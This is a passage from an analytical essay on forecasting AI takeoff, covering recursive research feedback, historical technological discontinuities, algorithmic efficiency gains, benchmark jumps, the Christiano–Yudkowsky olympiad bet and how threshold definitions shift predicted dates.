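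Capability can still rise extremely fast. In the smooth model with r above 1, the logarithm of A eventually grows exponentially. With a three-month delay and r at 1.39, the total number of doublings doubles about every 6.4 months. If A had doubled 20 times so far, it would have doubled about 40 times in total half a year later. The delay prevents A from becoming infinite in a finite time, but A still passes every finite threshold.

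A company could also slow the loop by moving some AI researchers to other work, such as safety. If it always moved half of them, T* would rise from 16.65 months to 44, but the explosion would still happen. To reduce the explosion to ordinary exponential growth, the company would have to move a larger share as capability rose, reaching 47% when A is ten times its initial value and 85% when A is a thousand times. Even then, safety research might not keep up, because it has its own difficulty and returns to labour. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, capability outgrows oversight even as the share of labour spent on oversight approaches 100%.

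### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Human researchers still do much of the work, so the feedback law for full automation does not yet apply. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a condition, which also covers partial automation, for progress to keep accelerating if the number of people and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In the version of 15 September, the product of three quantities must exceed 1.

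- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers can reach the same capability with less training computation. This return corresponds to r.
- The gain in research effort is the proportional increase that comes from a model one point higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index.
- The gain in capability is the number of index points that a given proportional rise in algorithmic efficiency adds.

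Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return to research 1. They estimate the gain in capability at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds 4.5 index points. Each point must then raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. They think Anthropic's staff probably overestimated the gain, and conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, although it seemed to be getting stronger.

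The conclusion is sensitive to the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return is 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% they calculate. But research effort may also be growing faster than that. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

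The 9% is also an average over a period in which the benefit of each point probably rose. The AI Futures Project's forecasters used a seven-month rise in uplift that equals roughly 14% per point if the index rises about 15 points a year, which is close to the threshold. But the gain per point may have been smaller, because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the usual trend.

Surveys of this kind are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR thought that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

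Anthropic has since published a more direct measure of automation. It released the figure on 17 September, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, and report that this share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

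The share of research work that AI does differs from how much it speeds research up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, with all tasks done in sequence, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast, and the remaining human tasks would limit any further gain. AI can also speed people up on tasks it doesn't lead, so 1.35 is not an estimate of AI's actual effect.

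An acceleration could also be temporary if AI improves only some parts of AI development. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power that one of them needs to almost nothing, overall efficiency nearly doubles, then stops rising until somebody improves the other. An observer could mistake the rapid growth before this plateau for the start of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues think such growth spurts are likely, because AI is better at research whose results a computer can check easily.

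Computing power could be another limit, because some experiments may give useful results only at close to the scale of the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to those runs. Researchers don't know whether it grows that fast, since some findings from very small experiments already carry over to much larger models.

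METR's October assessment of Anthropic measured the pace of progress itself and found that it had roughly doubled. METR's researchers worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and saw results for unreleased models, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as it had been since March 2024, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Growth in computing power did not explain the difference. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast.

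METR warned that the index may overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. The earlier period might also have been unusually slow. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the company's redactions partly by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

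A doubling of the pace could lead to very different futures. In the smooth feedback law, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the blow-up. If feedback alone had doubled the pace in the year to October 2026, the time left would have fallen from two years to one. METR's full range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3, would put the blow-up between 40 and 6 months after that October. But if the doubling came from researchers adopting coding agents, and they gained no further speed, progress would settle at about twice its old pace.

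Earlier data also fit a one-off change. Epoch AI compared several curves, including a hyperbolic one that reaches infinity on a fixed date, by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of its four measures of AI capability. For those three, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A new technique could produce this pattern without any feedback from AI to AI research.

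To separate feedback from one-off gains, researchers need to know how much of the pace of progress comes from better AI and how much from more staff and computing. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems for research. They found almost no data on the last of these.

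## Whether past progress has come in small steps or large ones

In all these models, small steps make the crossing date easier to predict than large ones. Nobody can observe the last steps to transformative AI before they happen, so a forecaster has to judge their size from other technologies or from the steps AI has already taken.

### Whether other technologies are evidence about AI

In the 2021 discussion, Rohin Shah started his forecast for AI from the share of past technologies that had made a sudden leap, perhaps 5%. Rob Bensinger thought this general rate becomes almost irrelevant once we know roughly how a technology works.

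Shah's estimate pools AI with other technologies. This assumes that, before looking at the details of each case, a forecaster has no reason to think AI more or less likely to leap than the rest. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable. The assumption doesn't require the technologies to resemble one another, or the forecaster to know why leaps are rare.

The reason some technologies leap affects how much a forecast for AI should change as we learn how AI works. Suppose that leaps depend only on luck in research, and that every technology has the same 5% chance of one. Learning how AI works then leaves the forecast at 5%. Now suppose instead that a technology's mechanism determines whether it leaps, and that one technology in 20 has a mechanism that makes it leap. The historical record would look the same, and someone who knows nothing about AI would again start at 5%. But if they then learned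 a fact about AI's mechanism that is ten times as likely to be true of a technology that leaps as of one that doesn't, their forecast should rise from 5% to 34%. To raise it to 50%, the fact would have to be 19 times as likely.

Shah agreed that details can outweigh the general rate. For example, he would give a randomly generated claim that a stranger keeps a fake skeleton in her house less than a 10% chance of being true, but a much higher chance if he learned that she ran a haunted house every Halloween. He knew of no comparable detail about AI, because he saw no reason to think the human brain is a different kind of thing from a neural network. Bensinger thought the human takeover of the world was such a detail. He accepted the form of Shah's argument but doubted that it was strong enough to make a sudden leap seem absurd. Their disagreement is therefore more about what human intelligence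 tells us about AI than about statistics.

Richard Ngo, another participant, thought that history is also evidence about how researchers work. Great leaps of insight are rare, so if one path to AGI needs such a leap and another doesn't, researchers will probably take the path that doesn't. Bensinger replied that this would not have helped anyone in 1800 predict the power of a nuclear bomb. He was right, but Ngo's point bears on when AGI will arrive, which depends on which path researchers complete first.

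People can also disagree about which cases to pool. Yudkowsky thought that natural selection, humans and AGI form an obvious group, but that its members are too few and too different for statistics. Christiano asked why present-day AI and *Homo erectus* shouldn't belong to it too. Including them makes the group look much more like a series of small steps.

### A search for jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, tried to count past leaps in progress in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The study covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. The group last updated it substantially in 2020.

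The researchers collected suggestions of sudden advances, found data for each and calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year and now reaches 800. It has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so it is 95 years ahead. The researchers counted a lead of more than ten years as a discontinuity and a lead of more than 100 years as a large one. They called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break obvious.

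They found 88 discontinuities, of which 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced all 14, because one event can break several trends at once.

| Event | What it improved | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | more than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
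| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy of explosives by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
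| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

These leads depend on how we extend the earlier trend. In about a thousand years, explosives went from half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power, which is two doublings. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, rates the first nuclear weapons at about 4,500 times the power of TNT. That is 11 more doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the earlier rate of doubling. If we extend the trend as a straight line instead, the same increase would have taken three million years.

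Whether an advance counts as a jump can depend on the curve fitted to earlier progress. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which fitted the same warships better. The hyperbolic curve reached infinite size in the late 1860s, but by many measures no one built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

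Some of the jumps came from gradual improvements that passed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but it couldn't fly far. Over the next 16 years, aeroplanes gradually became faster and able to fly further. The first to cross the Atlantic without stopping was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the record speed for the crossing jumped.

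The missile is a similar case. It is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it starts at a speed of at least about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane in 1957. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump. Forecasters can therefore sometimes predict a jump in the quantity people care about if they also track the quantity that limits it.

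Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this share as an upper bound for technologies in general, because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. On average, a trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for 14% of its total progress. The yearly rate is low partly because some records include many centuries of very slow progress.

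The share of progress is the more useful figure for forecasting a threshold crossing. In the earlier example, where drift and jumps each added 1 unit a year, half the paths crossed the threshold in a jump. Likewise, if large jumps supply 14% of progress, there is about a 14% chance that one of them carries a trend past a randomly chosen level. This is higher than Shah's 5%, but it comes from trends that the researchers selected for their jumps.

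The risk of a jump also varied with what the trend measured. The 16 trends in features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Of the six trends that measured roughly how well a product did its main job, only two had any discontinuity, and none had a large one. We would expect this pattern from Christiano's argument about crowded fields, since more people work on a product's main purpose than on its incidental features. A broad measure of AI capability is probably more like these six trends than like the size of ships, although six is a small sample.

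The study also included two trends in AI, and neither had a discontinuity of more than ten years. Chess program ratings rose so smoothly that a four-year lead over the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Soares compared to the Wright brothers' first flight, was only a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend was based on just two years of earlier contest results.

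Jumps often came with a lasting change of speed. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes this as a quick observation that still needs checking. If it holds for AI, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect an earlier crossing both because the remaining gap is smaller and because progress across it will probably be faster.

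These results changed Grace's mind somewhat. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which predates the full results, put the default chance of a large jump quite low and described the arguments that AGI is an exception as uncompelling, though not decisively so. In 2020 Grace wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not that common.

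The default chance in the earlier analysis leaves out measures that start from zero, as happens when machines first gain an ability. Bensinger would object that the first AI able to reason like a human scientist is such a case.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

To estimate how often technologies make leaps, we need a sample that wasn't chosen for its leaps. Nuño Sempere's *a prior for technological discontinuities* uses 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology. After reading briefly about each one, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He rated the discontinuity as big for 12 of the 50 technologies, or 24%.

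Sempere's 24% and AI Impacts' 32% are close but measure different things. In a comment on Sempere's post, a member of the AI Impacts team explained that their study had filtered candidates in stages. The team started with suggestions, dropped the weak ones after some quick research, collected data on the rest and kept only the jumps that were large and robust. The 32% is the share of strong candidates that passed the final filter. Sempere's 24% is closer to the share of all technologies that would have become strong candidates.

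If so, multiplying the two figures gives about 8% of technologies with a large, robust jump. Sempere had reached the same figure by guessing that a third of his 12 cases would pass AI Impacts' tests. AI Impacts had investigated eight of his 50 technologies and found large, robust jumps in three, which is consistent with his guess but does little to confirm it. He also thought the tests were too strict. For example, they exclude the fall in book prices after Gutenberg because the earlier price data are ambiguous.

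A yearly rate is harder to estimate because it depends on when each technology began. When Sempere counted from the earliest mention of each technology, the average wait for the first big discontinuity was 1,055 years, or a chance of about 0.1% a year. He then left out printing and counted from 1750, or later for younger technologies, and the average wait fell to 88 years, or about 1% a year.

Sempere raised his figures for AI to a 30% chance that it ever has a large, robust jump and, if it does, a 2% chance each year that the jump happens. Together, these imply about a 10% chance of such a jump in the next 20 years. He wrote that he had not made the adjustment in a principled way and might change it substantially with more thought.

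Shah thought 24% was reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history. But the dispute about AGI is over a jump at one particular point, as AI reaches roughly human level, which is less likely. He also noted that many people had been working on AI for 60 years, which should leave fewer easy discoveries, and that nobody could point to anything likely to cause a jump. These reasons put his estimate well below 5%, before he allowed for the chance that his reasoning was wrong.

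Shah also disputed some of Sempere's cases. Sempere had counted the transistor because of the MOSFET, a type invented in 1959 that later made integrated circuits possible. Shah replied that the first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors. Another commenter added that the cost of computation had kept falling at almost the same rate. The two sides agree on the transistor's history but measure its progress differently.

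### Smooth in inputs, but not always in time

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind assume that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps relative to computing power, research effort and data. They do not assume that progress will be smooth in calendar time. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, which would leave people very little time to react to each advance.

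Suppose a capability score rises by 5 points whenever inputs grow tenfold. If inputs grow tenfold every year, the score rises by 5 points a year. If a company increases its inputs a hundredfold overnight, the score rises by 10 points overnight. The same smooth relation holds in both cases, so a forecaster who knows it still has to predict how fast inputs will grow.

Commenters on Sempere's post disagreed in this way about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, which was ten times as many as the largest model of four months earlier. But its errors in predicting text were about as low as one would have expected from earlier, smaller models. One commenter therefore saw GPT-3 as continuous progress, with any jump being in how much OpenAI chose to spend.

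The same commenter considered how far a secret government project could get ahead. If the United States had spent about $1 trillion over five years while other projects cost about $100 million, its project would have been 10,000 times as large as its rivals. AI projects were then growing fast enough to increase that much in slightly less than four years, so the lead would have been too small to count as a discontinuity in AI Impacts' study. The possible lead shrinks as companies spend more in the open. However, another commenter recalled that some of the jumps in the study came from sudden spending. The Manhattan Project, for example, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

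### Where AI's efficiency gains came from

Progress in algorithms should be a better guide to new ideas because it excludes gains from computing power. Older evidence suggests that it came in small steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes Katja Grace's 2013 comparison of gains from better algorithms and better hardware in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem. The gains from algorithms were half to fully as large as those from hardware, and were fairly smooth over periods of years. Grace warned that the estimates might be optimistic, since people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast.

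For language models, a few ideas seem to account for most of the gain in training efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which innovations produced this fall.

They first removed modern features one at a time from a small model. Most of the features had reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than two. All the changes they tested, including the move to a new architecture, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Even with published estimates for innovations they could not test, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

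Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. They compared the Transformer, the 2017 architecture behind most language models today, with the LSTM, an older type of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest standard and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extended this trend to the computing budget of a typical notable model in 2023 to get the following breakdown.

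| Innovation | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two innovations account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms has been more punctuated than smooth exponential trends suggest. They describe long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture.

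These figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters. They also depend on how fast the LSTM improves with scale, which few people have studied. The original total, 22,000, was 6.5 times as large. If many small innovations account for the missing factor of 6.5, the Transformer's share falls to 59% and the combined share of the two innovations falls to 72%. The analysis stops in 2023, so it leaves out the training methods behind reasoning models, which by another estimate are equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation.

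Even if the breakdown is right, the Transformer's benefits did not arrive all at once. Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage over the LSTM at about 77 times for the computing budgets of 2017, and the advantage grew as budgets did. The computation behind notable models has risen 4.1-fold a year. If the advantage grows as the 0.35th power of computation, it rises by a factor of

4.1^0.35 ≈ 1.64

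or 64% a year, close to the 63% they report for recent models compared with the LSTM. Nobody has to discover anything new for this growth to continue. If we compare the same recent models with an ordinary Transformer instead, their advantage stays at a factor of two, and the measured rate of progress is zero.

This history partly supports both views. A single idea made most of the difference, as the rare-jump view holds. But the idea took effect over years, as computing power grew, so the trend in efficiency stayed fairly smooth and a gradualist could have extrapolated it successfully. Neither side could easily have recognised the idea's importance in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an improvement of this kind can look modest in small experiments, and that some ideas might even do worse at small scale but better at large scale.

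This also affects the feedback described in the previous section. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training computation to use them. In that case, AI researchers could discover much better algorithms, but capability would not leap until more chips were available.

### Steps in AI's test scores

The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. No new record raised the best score by more than about 6 points, which is about five months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

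The records did cluster, however. In late 2024 three models from OpenAI's o1 family, its first reasoning models, together added about 13 points, or nearly a third of the whole rise. The best score had gained only 3 or 4 points in the previous 18 months, and at that pace 13 points would have taken more than five years. This is not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, and 18 months is too short to establish a trend. But the index has risen much faster since o1 than before it, which fits Grace's observation that jumps and changes of speed tend to occur together.

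We can use the size of the largest step to see how much randomness such steps would add to a forecast. Suppose the next 42 points come entirely in jumps of 6 points, which arrive at random once every 5.1 months on average. Seven jumps then take 36 months on average, with a standard deviation of

√7 × 5.1 ≈ 14 months

Smaller jumps would make the standard deviation smaller. This calculation assumes that future jumps will be no larger than past ones. The record is too short to confirm that, because three and a half years without a larger jump are compatible with such jumps happening almost once a year on average. The calculation also assumes that jumps are independent, which the cluster in late 2024 makes doubtful.

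Scores on individual tests can rise much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The 63% comes from the foundation's standard test software, which the foundation treats as the fair way to compare models. If no other system set a record in between, the best score rose in two steps of about 30 points each.

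The steps look less equal if we divide each score by its shortfall from 100%. This ratio can be more informative than the score itself because a given change in capability moves a score very little near 0% or 100%. The ratio rose 86-fold between March and July but only fourfold between July and September.

The capabilities index stayed close to its usual pace while the ARC-AGI-3 score rose fast. Both measurements can be accurate, because a single test covers a narrow range of difficulty. Systems score almost nothing until they reach that range, and may then pass through it within months even if their underlying ability improves steadily. The index combines many tests that systems pass at different times, so the jumps largely average out. If transformative AI depends on one missing ability, its arrival may look more like the rise on ARC-AGI-3 than like the index.

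### The olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one question about AI that was soon settled and on which their forecasts differed. It was whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that he put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Christiano had looked up past questions and medal thresholds before settling on his figure, and Yudkowsky had spent less time on his.

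In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the announcement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei. The model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. According to a comment under Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

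Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but not by much. If we take the probabilities as exactly 16% and 8%, the evidence favours him by

0.16/0.08 = 2

Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now give Yudkowsky's forecast a weight of two thirds. If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Yudkowsky had only said that his probability was at least 16%, and a higher figure would have given his forecast more weight. Christiano invited him to state a higher figure in advance, but eventually treated the forecast as 16%.

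Even a factor of two may be too large a change, and one commenter argued for a far smaller one because neither man had studied the question for long. The forecasts also depended on more than the two men's theories of AI progress. Christiano thought the hardest problems would be very difficult for machines, but that an AI could win gold in a year when several problems happened to suit it. There were four contests in which this could happen.

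Christiano had written down in advance that a gold medal would lead him to expect transformative AI sooner and more suddenly. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very rapid takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Each change implies that he thought a gold medal was about twice as likely if the outcome was going to happen as if it was not.

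But he also wrote that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. Few people had worked on automated theorem proving, so there was almost no trend to extend, and the field had little economic value. The actual result fits this argument less well, because OpenAI said that it had not relied on narrow, task-specific methods. The medal came partly from the large and crowded effort to improve language models in general. An AI had also reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier, so although Christiano had underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, the improvement itself may have been fairly gradual.

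Many more questions of this kind would be needed to decide between the two forecasters. Suppose 16% was the right probability for each question. Most questions would then shift the odds towards Christiano by a factor of 1.1, and about one in six would shift them towards Yudkowsky by a factor of two. On average, each question would shift the odds towards Yudkowsky by only 3.5%, so it would take nearly 90 independent questions to favour him by 20 to 1.

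Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding other disagreements that events would settle in time. Yudkowsky listed several developments that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. But Christiano would win a bet on this only shortly before AI transformed the world, and Yudkowsky could collect only if the world was about to end.

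## How the definition of the threshold changes the forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky could settle the olympiad question because the contest sets an official score for a gold medal. Thresholds for transformative AI are rarely so clear. Two forecasters who agree on exactly what AI will be able to do in each future year can still give different dates if they define the threshold differently.

### Steep tests

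AI can cross a threshold suddenly even if its abilities improve smoothly. Suppose a task has 50 steps, an AI system completes each step with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the system completes the whole task with probability p⁵⁰, which is 8% when p is 0.95 and 61% when p is 0.99. Somebody who tests only whole tasks would see the system go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding, even though its success rate on each step rose by only four percentage points.

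In the table below, the chance of a mistake on each step starts at 10% and halves every year.

| Year | Success on one step | On 5 steps | On 50 steps | On 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 59% | 0.5% | about 0 |
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 8% | about 0 |
| 2 | 97.5% | 88% | 28% | about 0 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 94% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 97% | 73% | 4% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 98% | 86% | 21% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 99% | 92% | 46% |

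The system reaches a 50% success rate on the 50-step task after 2.9 years and on the 500-step task after 6.2 years. Raising the required success rate on the 50-step task to 90% delays the crossing to 5.6 years, and raising it to 99% delays it to 9.0 years. If the error rate took two years to halve instead of one, all these times would double. The number of steps matters less if the system can notice and correct its own mistakes.

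A dispute about language models centred on this effect. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. For example, versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers until they had 13 billion parameters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharpness often came from the scoring. A test that accepts only the exact answer gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they instead counted how many symbols were wrong, the same family of models improved smoothly. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

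Scoring doesn't explain every sudden improvement. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that performance on some tasks stays at the level of guessing until a model's error in predicting text falls below a certain value, even under smooth scoring rules. An all-or-nothing test may also be the right one. An accountant, for example, can't use a nearly correct sum. A smoother measure can still give a forecaster some warning before a model passes such a test.

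Later evidence suggests that AI is improving gradually at ordinary office work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of job duties, and collected over 60,000 evaluations. They found little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends persist, they expect success rates of 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

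Even on this smooth path, the date depends strongly on the required success rate. If the odds of success keep growing at the rate implied by a rise from 60% to 70% in 15 months, models would reach 90% in about 2029 but 99% only in about 2036. Mertens and colleagues also counted work as successful if its quality was minimally sufficient, and a stricter standard would give later dates.

### "Any", "all" and "almost all"

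Many definitions of advanced AI combine several requirements. Suppose there are three, each with an independent, exponentially distributed wait of five years on average. If meeting any one of them is enough, the rates add up to 0.6 a year and the mean wait is

5/3 ≈ 1.7 years

If AI must meet all three, we add the wait for the first, the wait for one of the remaining two and the wait for the last:

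5/3 + 5/2 + 5/1 ≈ 9.2 years

The chance of crossing the threshold within a year is 45% if meeting any one requirement counts and 0.6% if all of them must be met. Two people who agree about every requirement could therefore sound like an alarmist and a sceptic if they define the threshold differently.

The difference between "any" and "all" is smaller when the requirements depend on a common cause. Suppose half of each requirement's rate comes from a single breakthrough that would satisfy all three at once. The mean wait for each requirement is still five years, but the mean becomes 2.5 years for "any" and 7.5 years for "all". If the breakthrough were the only way to meet any of them, both means would be five years.

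With many requirements, the last few account for much of the wait. The next table shows the time until AI can do a given number out of 100 tasks, again with independent waits that average five years.

| Tasks required | Mean wait (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| 99 | 20.9 | 4.0 |
| All 100 | 25.9 | 6.4 |

A forecaster who knew the rates could predict to within about a year when AI will do half the tasks. Forecasting when it will do all of them is much harder, because the date depends on whichever task comes last. Definitions that cover "every task" or "99% of remote jobs" have this problem, and the last tasks may matter little to society.

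### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about two such definitions since 2016. High-level machine intelligence arrives when machines working without human help can do any task to a higher standard than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider whether this is feasible and to ignore whether anyone adopts it.

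Each date in the table below is the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability. The dates in the earlier rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The latest edition of the survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026 and uses answers from December 2024. The dates in the last row come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

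| Year of survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date forecast for all occupations should be no later than the date forecast for all tasks. The blogger TheZvi asked in *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* whether respondents really expect AI to do everything better than people, including AI research, and then leave human jobs in place for generations.

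Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and to name an occupation that would be among the last. Thinking through hard cases may have made them more cautious. They may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations.

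Another possible reason is that respondents included adoption despite the instruction. A literature review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes the occupations question as requiring both capability and economic deployment. If specialists can read the question this way, some respondents probably did too.

The way a question is asked can change the forecast even when the threshold stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of being reached, and the other half for the probability that it would be reached by a given year. For machines that can do every task, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first form and 34 years away with the second. They don't know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

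In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that people had cited the tasks date far more widely than the occupations date. He combined both questions into one forecast with a median of 2073, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. To combine respondents' forecasts, he took the median of their probabilities, whereas earlier analyses took the mean, but he had very little confidence that the median was better.

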